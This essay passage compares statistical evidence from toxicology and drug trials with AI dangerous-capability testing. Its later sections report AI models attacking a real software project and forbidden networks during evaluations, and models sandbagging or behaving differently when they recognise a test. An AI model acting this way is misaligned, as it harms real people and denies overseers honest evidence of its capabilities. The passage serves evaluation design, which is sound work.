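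Counting patients works poorly for a harm that is already common. People with type 2 diabetes have many heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so no large trial will have zero. A bound is still possible, but it has to apply to the risk ratio, meaning the rate of heart attacks and similar events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two such bounds, both on the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval:

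- **Below 1.8:** the company should show this before it applies for approval.
- **Below 1.3:** if the company has not shown this by the time of approval, it will generally have to do so in a trial afterwards.

Suppose a company runs a small trial and ten patients in each group have a heart attack or stroke. The estimated risk ratio is 1, and the difference is not significant. But the confidence interval extends to about 2.4, so the drug could more than double the risk. The company would pass under a rule that asked only for a non-significant difference, and would have no reason to run a larger trial. It would fail under the 2008 guidance because the upper bound is above 1.8. FDA also considered the estimate itself, and wrote that a ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

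Meeting the stricter bound requires many more events. In a trial with two equal groups and d events in total, the upper end of the confidence interval is roughly the estimated ratio multiplied by e^(3.92/√d). For a drug that has no effect on the heart, a company needs about 122 events to have a 90 percent chance of getting the upper end below 1.8, and about 611 to get it below 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, collecting 611 events requires following 10,000 patients for about three years. FDA advised companies to enrol older and sicker patients, who have more events and would be likely to take the drug anyway.

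FDA later dropped the requirement. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the 2008 guidance, explains that none of the completed heart trials had found a higher risk of the events caused by blocked blood vessels, and some had found a lower one. The draft returns to setting minimum numbers of patients, much larger than ICH's. It recommends that at least 1,500 patients take a new diabetes drug for a year and 500 for two years, and that the trials include at least 600 people with existing heart disease. If 1,500 patients go a year without a particular serious side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.2 percent, compared with 3 percent for ICH's 100 patients. FDA may still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if earlier trials raise concern. The series of large heart trials, each able to detect a moderate increase in risk, justified dropping the requirement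 much better than a series of small trials with no significant difference would have.

### How many prompts a clean AI test needs

The same formulas apply to tests of AI models. A trial can be one dangerous request, where the event is a harmful answer, or one attempt at a dangerous task, where the event is success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out what evaluators can conclude from a clean run on a set of prompts.

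Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate, p, with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate, since safety reports commonly claim a reduction of one half. The likelihood ratio for a clean run of n prompts is (1 − p)^n divided by (1 − p/2)^n. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If p is one in 1,000, the ratio for a clean run on AdvBench is 0.77, and somebody who began with even odds would end up giving the unacceptable rate a probability of about 44 percent. If p is one in 100, the ratio is about 0.07 and the probability falls to 7 percent.

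The ratio of 0.77 comes from comparing a rate of one in 1,000 with half that rate, and those are harder to tell apart than one in 1,000 and zero. Comparing against a model that never gives a harmful answer would give a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, in which a model with a given harm rate gives no harmful answers in the whole test.

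| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model causes harm on one in 100 prompts, testers need 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harm, and so wrongly certifying the model, below 5 percent. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Both numbers are close to three divided by the harm rate, which is the rule of three rearranged to give the sample size.

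Existing test suites are large enough to detect common harms but too small to detect rare ones. Kaur audited eight public suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to detect a harm rate of one in 100, but none has enough to detect a rate of one in 1,000. The suites are even less adequate for showing that a new model is safer than an old one. AdvBench has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the largest suite has a 59.3 percent chance. An 80 percent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

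The audit measures the size of the suites and provides little information about their quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight, so only the number of prompts differed. Two of the suites don't really measure a rate of harmful answers, because one tests whether models refuse harmless requests and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points. The conclusion about rare harms still holds, because 520 independent trials cannot rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000 on the prompts used, however good those prompts are.

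Kaur also finds, less intuitively, that a single harmful answer in 520 can be evidence for the lower harm rate, because testers should expect about five if the rate is one in 100. This reasoning works when testers want to know how often a model misbehaves. If they want to know whether it can do something at all, a single success that they can reproduce nearly settles the question.

### Prompts that resemble each other

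All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but they usually are not. Test designers often write one template and vary it, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model for exact work.

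Toxicologists face this problem with litters, because littermates tend to respond alike. Ten pups from one mother therefore provide less information than ten unrelated pups. Gift and colleagues suggest that when researchers expose animals before birth and do not spread littermates across the dose groups, the analysis should treat each mother as the unit or allow for the correlation within litters. For the beta-binomial model, which allows for this correlation, Kaur cites a 1975 paper by Williams on reproductive toxicology experiments. AI testers could adopt these methods almost unchanged.

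AI developers would first have to publish the numbers. In a preliminary review of nine documents that developers had released about their leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the answers were correlated. A published rodent study, by contrast, normally gives the number of animals with each kind of tumour in each group.

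If an expert attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the model's reply to the last, Kaur counts this as one trial, but it can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose that such a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, the ratio rises to 0.67, and five failed campaigns in a row provide slightly less evidence than one did at the 10 percent rate. These success rates are invented, and testers could measure the rate for dangerous models only by running the campaign on a model known to be dangerous.

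For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts. If no one can afford more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the higher harm rate is the true one once that rate is below about one in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, since nobody has measured it well.

### Putting the burden on the claim of absence

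*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) starts from a success rate that would be dangerous and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject it. A small evaluation therefore cannot clear a model. The usual statistical test assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against this, so a small study favours the conclusion of no effect. The 2008 diabetes guidance applied the same reasoning as the paper, but to a risk ratio instead of a success rate.

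If a 5 percent success rate would be dangerous, a model must fail all of 59 attempts before a developer can conclude that its rate is lower. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 93 attempts in total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the policy claims made with them.

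They also propose testing in sequence, which means checking the evidence after every attempt and stopping once it is strong enough. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a success rate of 5 percent from one of 1 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

1. The developer starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 in favour of the lower rate.
2. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate.
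3. Each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth.
4. If the ratio reaches 19, the developer concludes that the rate is low. If it falls to one nineteenth, the developer concludes that it is high.

A run of 72 failures clears the model, and one success along the way adds about 39 to the number of failures required. Two successes in the first eight attempts end the test with the opposite verdict. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 181 attempts, while the sequential test takes about 110 on average if the true success rate is 1 percent. This fits Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that sequential testing can reduce the number of trials by up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. The reduction matters most when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, for example when it takes a model many hours. The developer must fix the stopping rule in advance, since stopping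 whenever the results look good would make the error rates meaningless.

Developers usually test for several capabilities at once, which increases the chance of wrongly clearing a model. If a model is exactly at the dangerous level on ten unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5 percent chance of missing it, the chance of at least one miss is 40 percent. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a dangerous rate of 1 percent, this raises the number of clean attempts required for each capability from 299 to 528. Testing many organs in a rodent study mainly adds false alarms, but testing many capabilities adds false reassurance because the evaluation has to demonstrate safety rather than harm.

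### When the user can try again

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 20 attempts. Its success rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound. Even a much lower rate might be enough for a user who keeps trying. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent.

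To show that a user is unlikely ever to succeed, testers need to make many more attempts than the user will. If n attempts all fail, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). When k equals n, this is 95 percent, so 20 clean attempts barely limit the estimated risk from a user who will also make 20. To lower the bound to 5 percent, testers need about 58 clean attempts for each one the user can make, or roughly 5,800 for a user who will try 100 times.

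The user's ability to recognise a success determines whether the rate per try or the rate over many tries matters more. Someone who asks a model for code to break into a computer can run each version and see whether it works, so failed tries waste little time. Given several attempts, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited the software flaws that it had missed on its first. Someone who asks for instructions to make a pathogen may be unable to tell one right answer from 99 wrong ones, and checking each in a laboratory could take weeks. For that user, the rate per try is closer to the right measure. A better-trained user, or one with a second model to check the answers, would need fewer laboratory tests.

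The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, which is often wrong. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that the model has a 1 percent chance of success on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in 100 and never on the rest. In the first case, 100 tries at the same task give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In the second, retrying makes no difference, but a user whose task is the one in 100 will succeed on the first try.

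Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, a model from 2023, show how a report can leave out how often a model fails on a given prompt. Kaur recounts that the company tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2 percent per prompt, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Readers cannot work out the rate per answer, because the company did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were harmful, so a user who sent it five times would have had about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. To show such a risk, testers would have to report both the share of tasks on which a model ever succeeds and how often it succeeds on each of those.

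### What cheap repetition can and cannot fix

AI testers can use much larger samples than toxicologists can. To rule out a tumour rate of 1 in 1,000 at a single dose, a toxicologist would have to keep about 3,000 animals for two years and find no tumours in any of them, and could not use the animals again. An AI tester can run 3,000 copies of the same model at once, which costs little for short tasks with automatic scoring. The tester can also change one thing, such as the tools the model has, and repeat the entire test with everything else the same. For tasks like these, it is hard to justify an evaluation of only 20 attempts.

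But repetition reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Ten thousand failures at one task give a bound of 0.03 percent for that task, with those tools and instructions, but may be weak evidence about a different task. A toxicologist would have the same difficulty after testing 10,000 rats of a single inbred strain. If the tools are poor, or the model is sandbagging, all 10,000 attempts can fail for that reason, and the calculated bound will be far too low. Testers limited to 10,000 attempts would often learn more from 100 attempts at each of 100 varied tasks than from 10,000 at one.

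The advantage mostly disappears in uplift studies, because testers can copy the model but not the participants. A study that sends novices into a real laboratory has to recruit, train and supervise each of them, much as a clinical trial does. With 50 people in each group, it has the same statistical power as the rodent comparison. If nobody succeeds without the model, at least five of the 50 people using it must succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The study would therefore have a 43 percent chance of missing a model that enabled one novice in ten to succeed.

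## How can testers show that they would have found the harm?

A large sample makes testers less likely to miss a harm by chance. But if the dose is too low or the animals cannot respond, a test on 1,000 rats will miss the harm just as a test on 50 would. Toxicologists therefore want evidence, ideally from the same study, that a real effect would have shown up.

### How high the top dose must be

EPA considers the top dose in an animal cancer study adequate if it produces some toxic effects without unduly raising deaths from causes other than cancer or seriously harming the animals' nutrition and health. If the chemical damages no particular organ, researchers can look instead for slower weight gain over the animals' lives. A top dose that causes neither toxicity nor a change in weight gain is generally inadequate, because the animals could probably have tolerated more and a higher dose might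 have caused tumours.

The dose can also be too high. Animals that die early have no time to develop tumours, so EPA may not accept a lack of tumours in groups with poor survival as a negative result. EPA generally still judges the study negative if it included well-spaced lower doses that caused neither severe toxicity nor tumours.

Apparent signs of toxicity can be misleading. For example, rats may eat less and gain less weight only because they dislike the taste of the dosed feed. EPA tells its assessors to check for this. Rats tolerate almost any amount of some chemicals, so testers cap the dose at a practical limit, such as 5 percent of the feed or 1 gram per kilogram of body weight by stomach tube.

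EPA can still use a negative study whose doses were too low to help narrow down the doses at which a chemical might cause cancer. If rats given up to 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day show neither toxicity nor tumours, a large effect below that dose would probably have been visible. This result is more useful for a chemical that people encounter in millionths of a gram than for one that workers absorb at nearly the tested dose.

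### Effort in place of dose

Elicitation is the closest equivalent of dose in AI testing. Testers can increase it with more computing time, more attempts, better tools or extra training. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored much higher with better supporting software.

Newer models also benefit from more effort. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. It set a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects that it would have improved further with a larger budget. A toxicologist would probably say that the top dose, here the token budget, was too low. A failure on these ranges is evidence only that the model could not complete the attack with the tools and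 tokens it was given.

Mythos Preview failed to complete one range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. This is like a cancer study in which the rats die of something else before tumours can form. Testers could learn more by starting some runs beyond the office part of the network.

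Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, so testers can mistake a refusal for inability. When rats refuse feed containing a chemical, toxicologists can put the chemical directly into the animals' stomachs. AI developers can similarly test a version of the model without refusal training and switch off the filters around it. AISI disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks when it tested several models in July 2026, according to the XenoSpectrum news article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

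Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible at biology and cyberattack tasks, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" level. This is better evidence than a failure by the ordinary version would have been, because a malicious user could retrain the model too. But it holds only if OpenAI trained the model about as well as such a user would.

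The comparison with dose is limited because AI testers know of no ceiling on elicitation. Toxicologists can tell roughly when they have reached the maximum dose, since a high enough dose of almost any chemical makes an animal ill. But a model's score may level off with one set of tools and rise again with another, so a plateau shows only that more of the same effort will not help.

AI testers could still agree on a practical limit, as toxicologists did for mild chemicals. For example, they could use at least as much computing power and expertise as the most capable attacker they are worried about. This would make negative results easier to compare, but it would not rule out capabilities that more effort might reveal. Testers would also have to raise the limit as attackers' tools improved.

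### A heart study with a built-in check

Drug regulators check whether a study could have detected a harm by asking for a positive control, a treatment whose effect researchers already know. If the study doesn't detect that effect, its negative result for the new drug is weak evidence that the drug is safe.

The best-developed example is testing drugs for effects on heart rhythm. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A longer interval makes a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes more likely, which can lead to sudden death. Several drugs have left the market because of this risk. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline usually called E14, therefore calls for most new drugs that circulate in the body to be tested in a "thorough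 QT study", typically in healthy volunteers and early in development.

The volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or the positive control, which is most often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. In some studies each volunteer takes all three in turn. The researchers correct the QT interval for heart rate and compare its average under the drug with that under the placebo at several times after dosing. The study is negative if the upper bound of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval around the largest difference is below 10 milliseconds. ICH chose this cutoff to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade de pointes.

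The positive control has to pass a test of its own. ICH (2022), in a set of questions and answers on the guideline, gives two conditions:

1. The control must lengthen the interval significantly, so the lower bound of its confidence interval must be above zero.
2. The study must be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A company can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5 milliseconds, or with one whose usual effect is close to 5.

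A control with a very large effect would prove little, since a study that detects a 30-millisecond effect might still miss a 5-millisecond one. Researchers can address this by checking whether the study detects the control's effect during the hours when it is weaker. The control's effect should also have roughly its usual size and timing. If it looks smaller than usual, the study may also be underestimating the new drug's effect.

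The invented results below show why the control is necessary.

| Study | Moxifloxacin's effect (lower bound) | New drug's effect (upper bound) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 ms (8 ms) | 2 ms (6 ms) | Negative |
| B | 11 ms (8 ms) | 6 ms (11 ms) | Positive |
| C | 2 ms (−1 ms) | 2 ms (6 ms) | Cannot be interpreted |

The new drug's results in studies A and C are identical. Without the moxifloxacin group, a regulator would have accepted both.

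A positive verdict means that the company will almost always have to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, but not that the drug causes dangerous rhythms. Routine ECGs are nearly always enough after a negative verdict.

ICH also recommends testing the drug well above the exposure that patients should reach, if this is safe. An effect that matters at ordinary concentrations should be larger and easier to see at higher ones. Since 2015, ICH has let a high enough exposure replace the positive control when researchers model how the QT interval changes with the drug's concentration in the blood. Researchers must usually reach twice the concentration that the maximum dose would produce in the worst realistic case, such as a patient with failing kidneys.

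If a company cannot reach such concentrations, laboratory and animal evidence of low risk can sometimes substitute. Without a positive control or this supporting evidence, regulators are reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. In that case, ICH says that an upper bound below 10 milliseconds makes an average effect as large as 20 milliseconds unlikely. The same measurement therefore supports a weaker claim when nobody has shown that the study was sensitive enough.

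Testers can also use positive controls to check new equipment. Continuous ECG recorders largely replaced older machines in these studies without formal validation, because the recorders had performed well in studies with a positive control. AI testers often change their supporting software and automatic graders, and could check each change by retesting a model whose abilities they already know.

### Rats that may not respond to oestrogen

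A study can also miss a harm because the animals are insensitive to the kind of effect the researchers are looking for. Scientists have argued for years about whether this happened in studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in some hard plastics and can linings that weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen.

In 2005, the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed 115 published animal studies of bisphenol A at low doses. Of these, 94 reported significant effects, but none of the 11 with industry funding did. They argued that many of the negative studies had used a strain of Sprague-Dawley rat unsuitable for studying responses to oestrogen. They also said that some industry-funded researchers had ignored the results of their positive controls. If so, those negative studies were not evidence of safety, however many rats they included.

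Other scientists answered with studies that included a positive control. In 2010, EPA researchers reported an experiment in which they gave pregnant and nursing Long-Evans rats, a different strain, either bisphenol A or ethinyl oestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in many contraceptive pills. Ethinyl oestradiol altered the behaviour, puberty and fertility of the female offspring, while bisphenol A did not at the low doses tested. A later US government programme, CLARITY-BPA, used Sprague-Dawley rats and also included ethinyl oestradiol. The higher of the two ethinyl oestradiol doses had clear effects on females, and FDA scientists judged the effects of bisphenol A to be minimal.

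Critics of CLARITY-BPA still considered the rats too insensitive. They argued that a response to the higher dose of a potent oestrogen did not show that the animals could respond to a small dose of a much weaker one. The objection is reasonable and matches ICH's requirement that a positive control be close to the smallest effect that matters. But an insensitive strain only makes a negative result uninformative, and is not evidence that bisphenol A does harm. The objection to Sprague-Dawley rats also does not explain the negative result in Long-Evans rats. The two sides would have had less to argue about if they had agreed beforehand on the strain and the smallest dose of oestrogen it had to respond to.

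AI testers can also set a test in which no model could show the ability being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's cyber challenges in July 2026 contained errors. The instructions put a network off limits even though the intended solution required it, so a model that obeyed them could not have solved the challenge as intended. XenoSpectrum also reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten runs with these instructions. An expert who had attempted the challenges under the same instructions would probably have found the mistake.

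### Reference models as positive controls

For AI, the natural positive control is a reference model that testers know has the dangerous capability. They would give it the same test as the model under evaluation, with the same tools and effort, and record how often the test detects the capability. If a model that can find and exploit software flaws fails a test of that skill, the test is faulty, and another model's failure on it provides little reassurance.

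The reference model should be only slightly more capable than the level that matters. A test that detects a far more capable model might still miss a borderline one, just as a test that detects a 30-millisecond change in the QT interval might miss a much smaller change. Testers could make a strong model a more useful control by limiting its tools or number of attempts until it only just reaches the level that matters.

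Testers have no reference model for a capability that no existing model has. A human expert can show that the task is possible, but not that testers know how to get a model to do it. An expert could be a better control in an uplift study, where researchers could add a group of novices who get the expert's help. If these novices did no better than those who worked alone, the study would probably also have missed a model that gave equally good help.

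Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models, but that almost none report how often their tests detect them. Kaur gives no count, so this is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which developers name the control and state both the test's detection rate and the rate at which it flags acceptable models.

### From detection rates to odds

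These two rates determine how much a negative result is worth. Kaur calls the detection rate q1 and the rate for acceptable models q0. A dangerous model therefore produces a negative result with probability 1 − q1, and an acceptable one with probability 1 − q0. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a negative result:

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1, as in the earlier example of an expert attacker, the ratio is 0.11, and a negative result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 10 percent. If q1 is only 0.3, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and the probability falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

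| Detection rate (q1) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 50% |

*Starting from even odds, with q0 at 0.1.*

When false alarms are rare, the strength of a negative result depends almost entirely on q1. If testers cut q0 from 0.1 to zero while q1 stays at 0.9, the probability of harm after a negative result falls only from 10 to 9 percent. This helps testers because Kaur considers q0 harder to measure than q1. If they can only put an upper limit on q0, they can use that limit in the formula to get a cautious estimate of how much the negative result lowers the probability of harm.

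Testers who don't know q1 should not assume the best case. If they think 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, their average chance of detecting a dangerous model is 0.6, and a negative result lowers a 50 percent probability that the model is dangerous only to about 31 percent.

A few reference models would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. If a test detects nine of ten reference models, the estimate of q1 is 0.9, but the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is about 0.61. If q1 were 0.61, the probability of danger after a negative result would be 30 percent instead of 10. To show with the same confidence that q1 is above 0.9, testers would need 29 independent reference models and have to detect every one. No developer is likely to have 29 separately built models with a given dangerous capability. Testing one model 29 times would show how reliably the test detects that model, but might reveal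 little about others.

The required q1 depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator should require a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01 before allowing release. With q0 at 0.1, a single test would have to detect at least 99.1 percent of dangerous models. A procedure that detects 90 percent would have to come out negative in three independent runs.

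### Models that recognise a test

Unlike chemicals, human volunteers may behave differently when they are being studied. This is one reason drug researchers use placebos and don't tell participants which treatment they are taking. ICH recommends that the people who read participants' ECGs also not know who took which treatment. An AI model may also behave differently when tested, because it reads the test itself, and the text may contain clues that the situation is artificial.

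In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. AISI later tested several models in simulated versions of the same situation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and wrote more often that they were being tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Each model then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator produced the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

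In this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Models that reasoned this way generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may also have contributed. A better-trained model should also behave well outside a test, but a model that was only reacting to the test might not, so the drop in attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

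OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left its results out of this part of the analysis. In the National Toxicology Program's terms, they judged the study inadequate for that model. This was the right decision, because readers could easily have mistaken a low attack rate for good behaviour.

Asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching what it does. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules of the task. But it went on attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked although they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. An evaluation made up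 only of questions would have missed most of this behavior.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. In the July tests, Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated, so a model may hurt people even when it believes it can't. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In separate tests of whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively did so, while Mythos Preview did in 7 percent of cases. AISI advised caution in interpreting these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

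These experiments measured what models choose to do, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of what models can do. But a model may also deliberately underperform on a capability test. Kaur points out that a detection rate measured on a reference model will be too high for a model that behaves differently when it recognises the test. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of reference models, but half of the dangerous models it is later used on recognise it and hold back. The real detection rate is 45 percent. With q0 at 0.1, a negative result then lowers a 50 percent probability that a model is dangerous to about 38 percent, instead of to 10 percent.

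## How much does a clean result in animals or on benchmarks say about the real world?

A positive control can show that a test detects harm in rats, but not that rats and people respond alike. AI testers have the same difficulty with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that stand in for real work. Drug researchers at least have a long record to check, because companies have given thousands of drugs to both animals and people. Researchers have compared the results several times to estimate how well a clean animal test predicts safety in people, but they still disagree.

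### Two readings of the animal record

In three papers, Jarrod Bailey, Michelle Thew and Michael Balls argued against trusting clean results from animal tests. They covered dogs in *An analysis of the use of dogs in predicting human toxicology* (2013), rats, mice and rabbits in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology* (2014), and monkeys in *Predicting Human Drug Toxicity and Safety via Animal Tests* (2015). Using public records on more than 2,000 drugs, they compared which side effects appeared in animals and which in people.

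They summarised the comparison with the inverse of the likelihood ratio for a negative result. This is the probability of a clean animal test if the drug is harmless to people, divided by the probability of a clean test if the drug harms them. A worthless test has an inverse ratio of 1, and a higher number means more reassurance. The table shows their median ratio for each species, and how a clean test changes the probability that a drug is harmless if that probability was 70 percent beforehand.

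| Species | Median inverse ratio | 70 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 1.02 | 70.4% |
| Dog | 1.10 | 72% |
| Rabbit | 1.12 | 72% |
| Mouse | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rat | 1.82 | 81% |

The average is about 74 percent. Bailey and colleagues concluded that neither science nor ethics can justify testing drugs on animals. Bailey and Thew worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, later renamed Cruelty Free International, and Balls was at a charity that seeks to replace animal experiments. These organisations provided most of their funding.

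Monticello and colleagues, who worked for Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Genentech and other drug companies, interpreted the record differently. In *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (2017), they compared animal results for 182 drugs with phase 1 trial results, organ by organ. A clean animal result was correct 86 percent of the time. They concluded that the absence of toxicity in animals "strongly predicts" the same outcome in people, and that their results support the current system.

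Clark and Steger-Hartmann (2018), in *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals*, studied more than 3,000 drugs and concluded that animal findings generally do predict human ones. Clark worked for Elsevier, which owns the database they used, and Steger-Hartmann worked for the drug company Bayer. But Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, point out that, like them, Clark and Steger-Hartmann did not find clean results in animals to be a good predictor of safety in people.

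Defenders of animal testing have also disputed the critics' figures. The British drug industry's trade association objected to features of the data set, and Bailey and colleagues published a rebuttal. Speaking of Research's *#Evergreen* (2021), a post by a group that supports animal research, accuses activists of misusing partly true statistics. Others argue from biology. Berridge, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Advancing Disease Modeling in Animal-Based Research in Support of Precision Medicine* (2018), defends the use of animals on the grounds that their anatomy, physiology and response to injury are very similar to ours, particularly in the heart and blood vessels.

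### How a weak test can have a high predictive value

The two sides' numbers are closer than their conclusions. In Monticello and colleagues' data, the animal tests detected 48 percent of the harms that appeared in people, and were clean in 84 percent of the cases where people came to no harm. The inverse ratio is therefore 84 divided by 52, or about 1.6. Their percentages also imply that people came to no harm in about 80 percent of cases overall. For 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the results would look like this:

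| | Harm in animals | No harm in animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in people | 96 | 104 | 200 |
| No harm in people | 128 | 672 | 800 |

A clean animal result is correct in 672 of 776 cases, or 87 percent, which matches the published 86 percent apart from rounding. But always predicting "no harm" would be right 80 percent of the time. The animal tests missed more than half of the harms, and the predictive value of a clean result is high mainly because few cases involved harm.

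Harm was uncommon because companies had already screened the drugs with computer models, cells and earlier animal studies, and dropped the worst, as Monticello and colleagues acknowledge. Bailey and Balls argue that the low rate of harm is due to this screening rather than the later animal tests. This is partly fair, but some of the screening was done on animals.

The critics' example shows how strong a test must be to make a large difference. A 70 percent chance that a drug is harmless means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1.

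- An inverse ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 2.8, or 74 percent.
- An inverse ratio of 1.6 raises them to 3.7, or 79 percent.
- An inverse ratio of 10 raises them to 23.3, or 96 percent.

Monticello and colleagues call a test diagnostic if its ratio is above 10. According to Bailey and Balls, none of their 36 inverse ratios for clean results reached that level, and 30 were 2 or lower.

Both sides can therefore be right, because they are answering different questions. A volunteer in a first human trial wants to know how often drugs at this stage prove harmless, which is the predictive value. A regulator deciding whether to keep requiring the animal study needs the likelihood ratio, which measures what the study adds. An AI developer that mostly tests small, weak models would likewise have a good record of correct negatives with almost any test.

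### The drugs missing from the records

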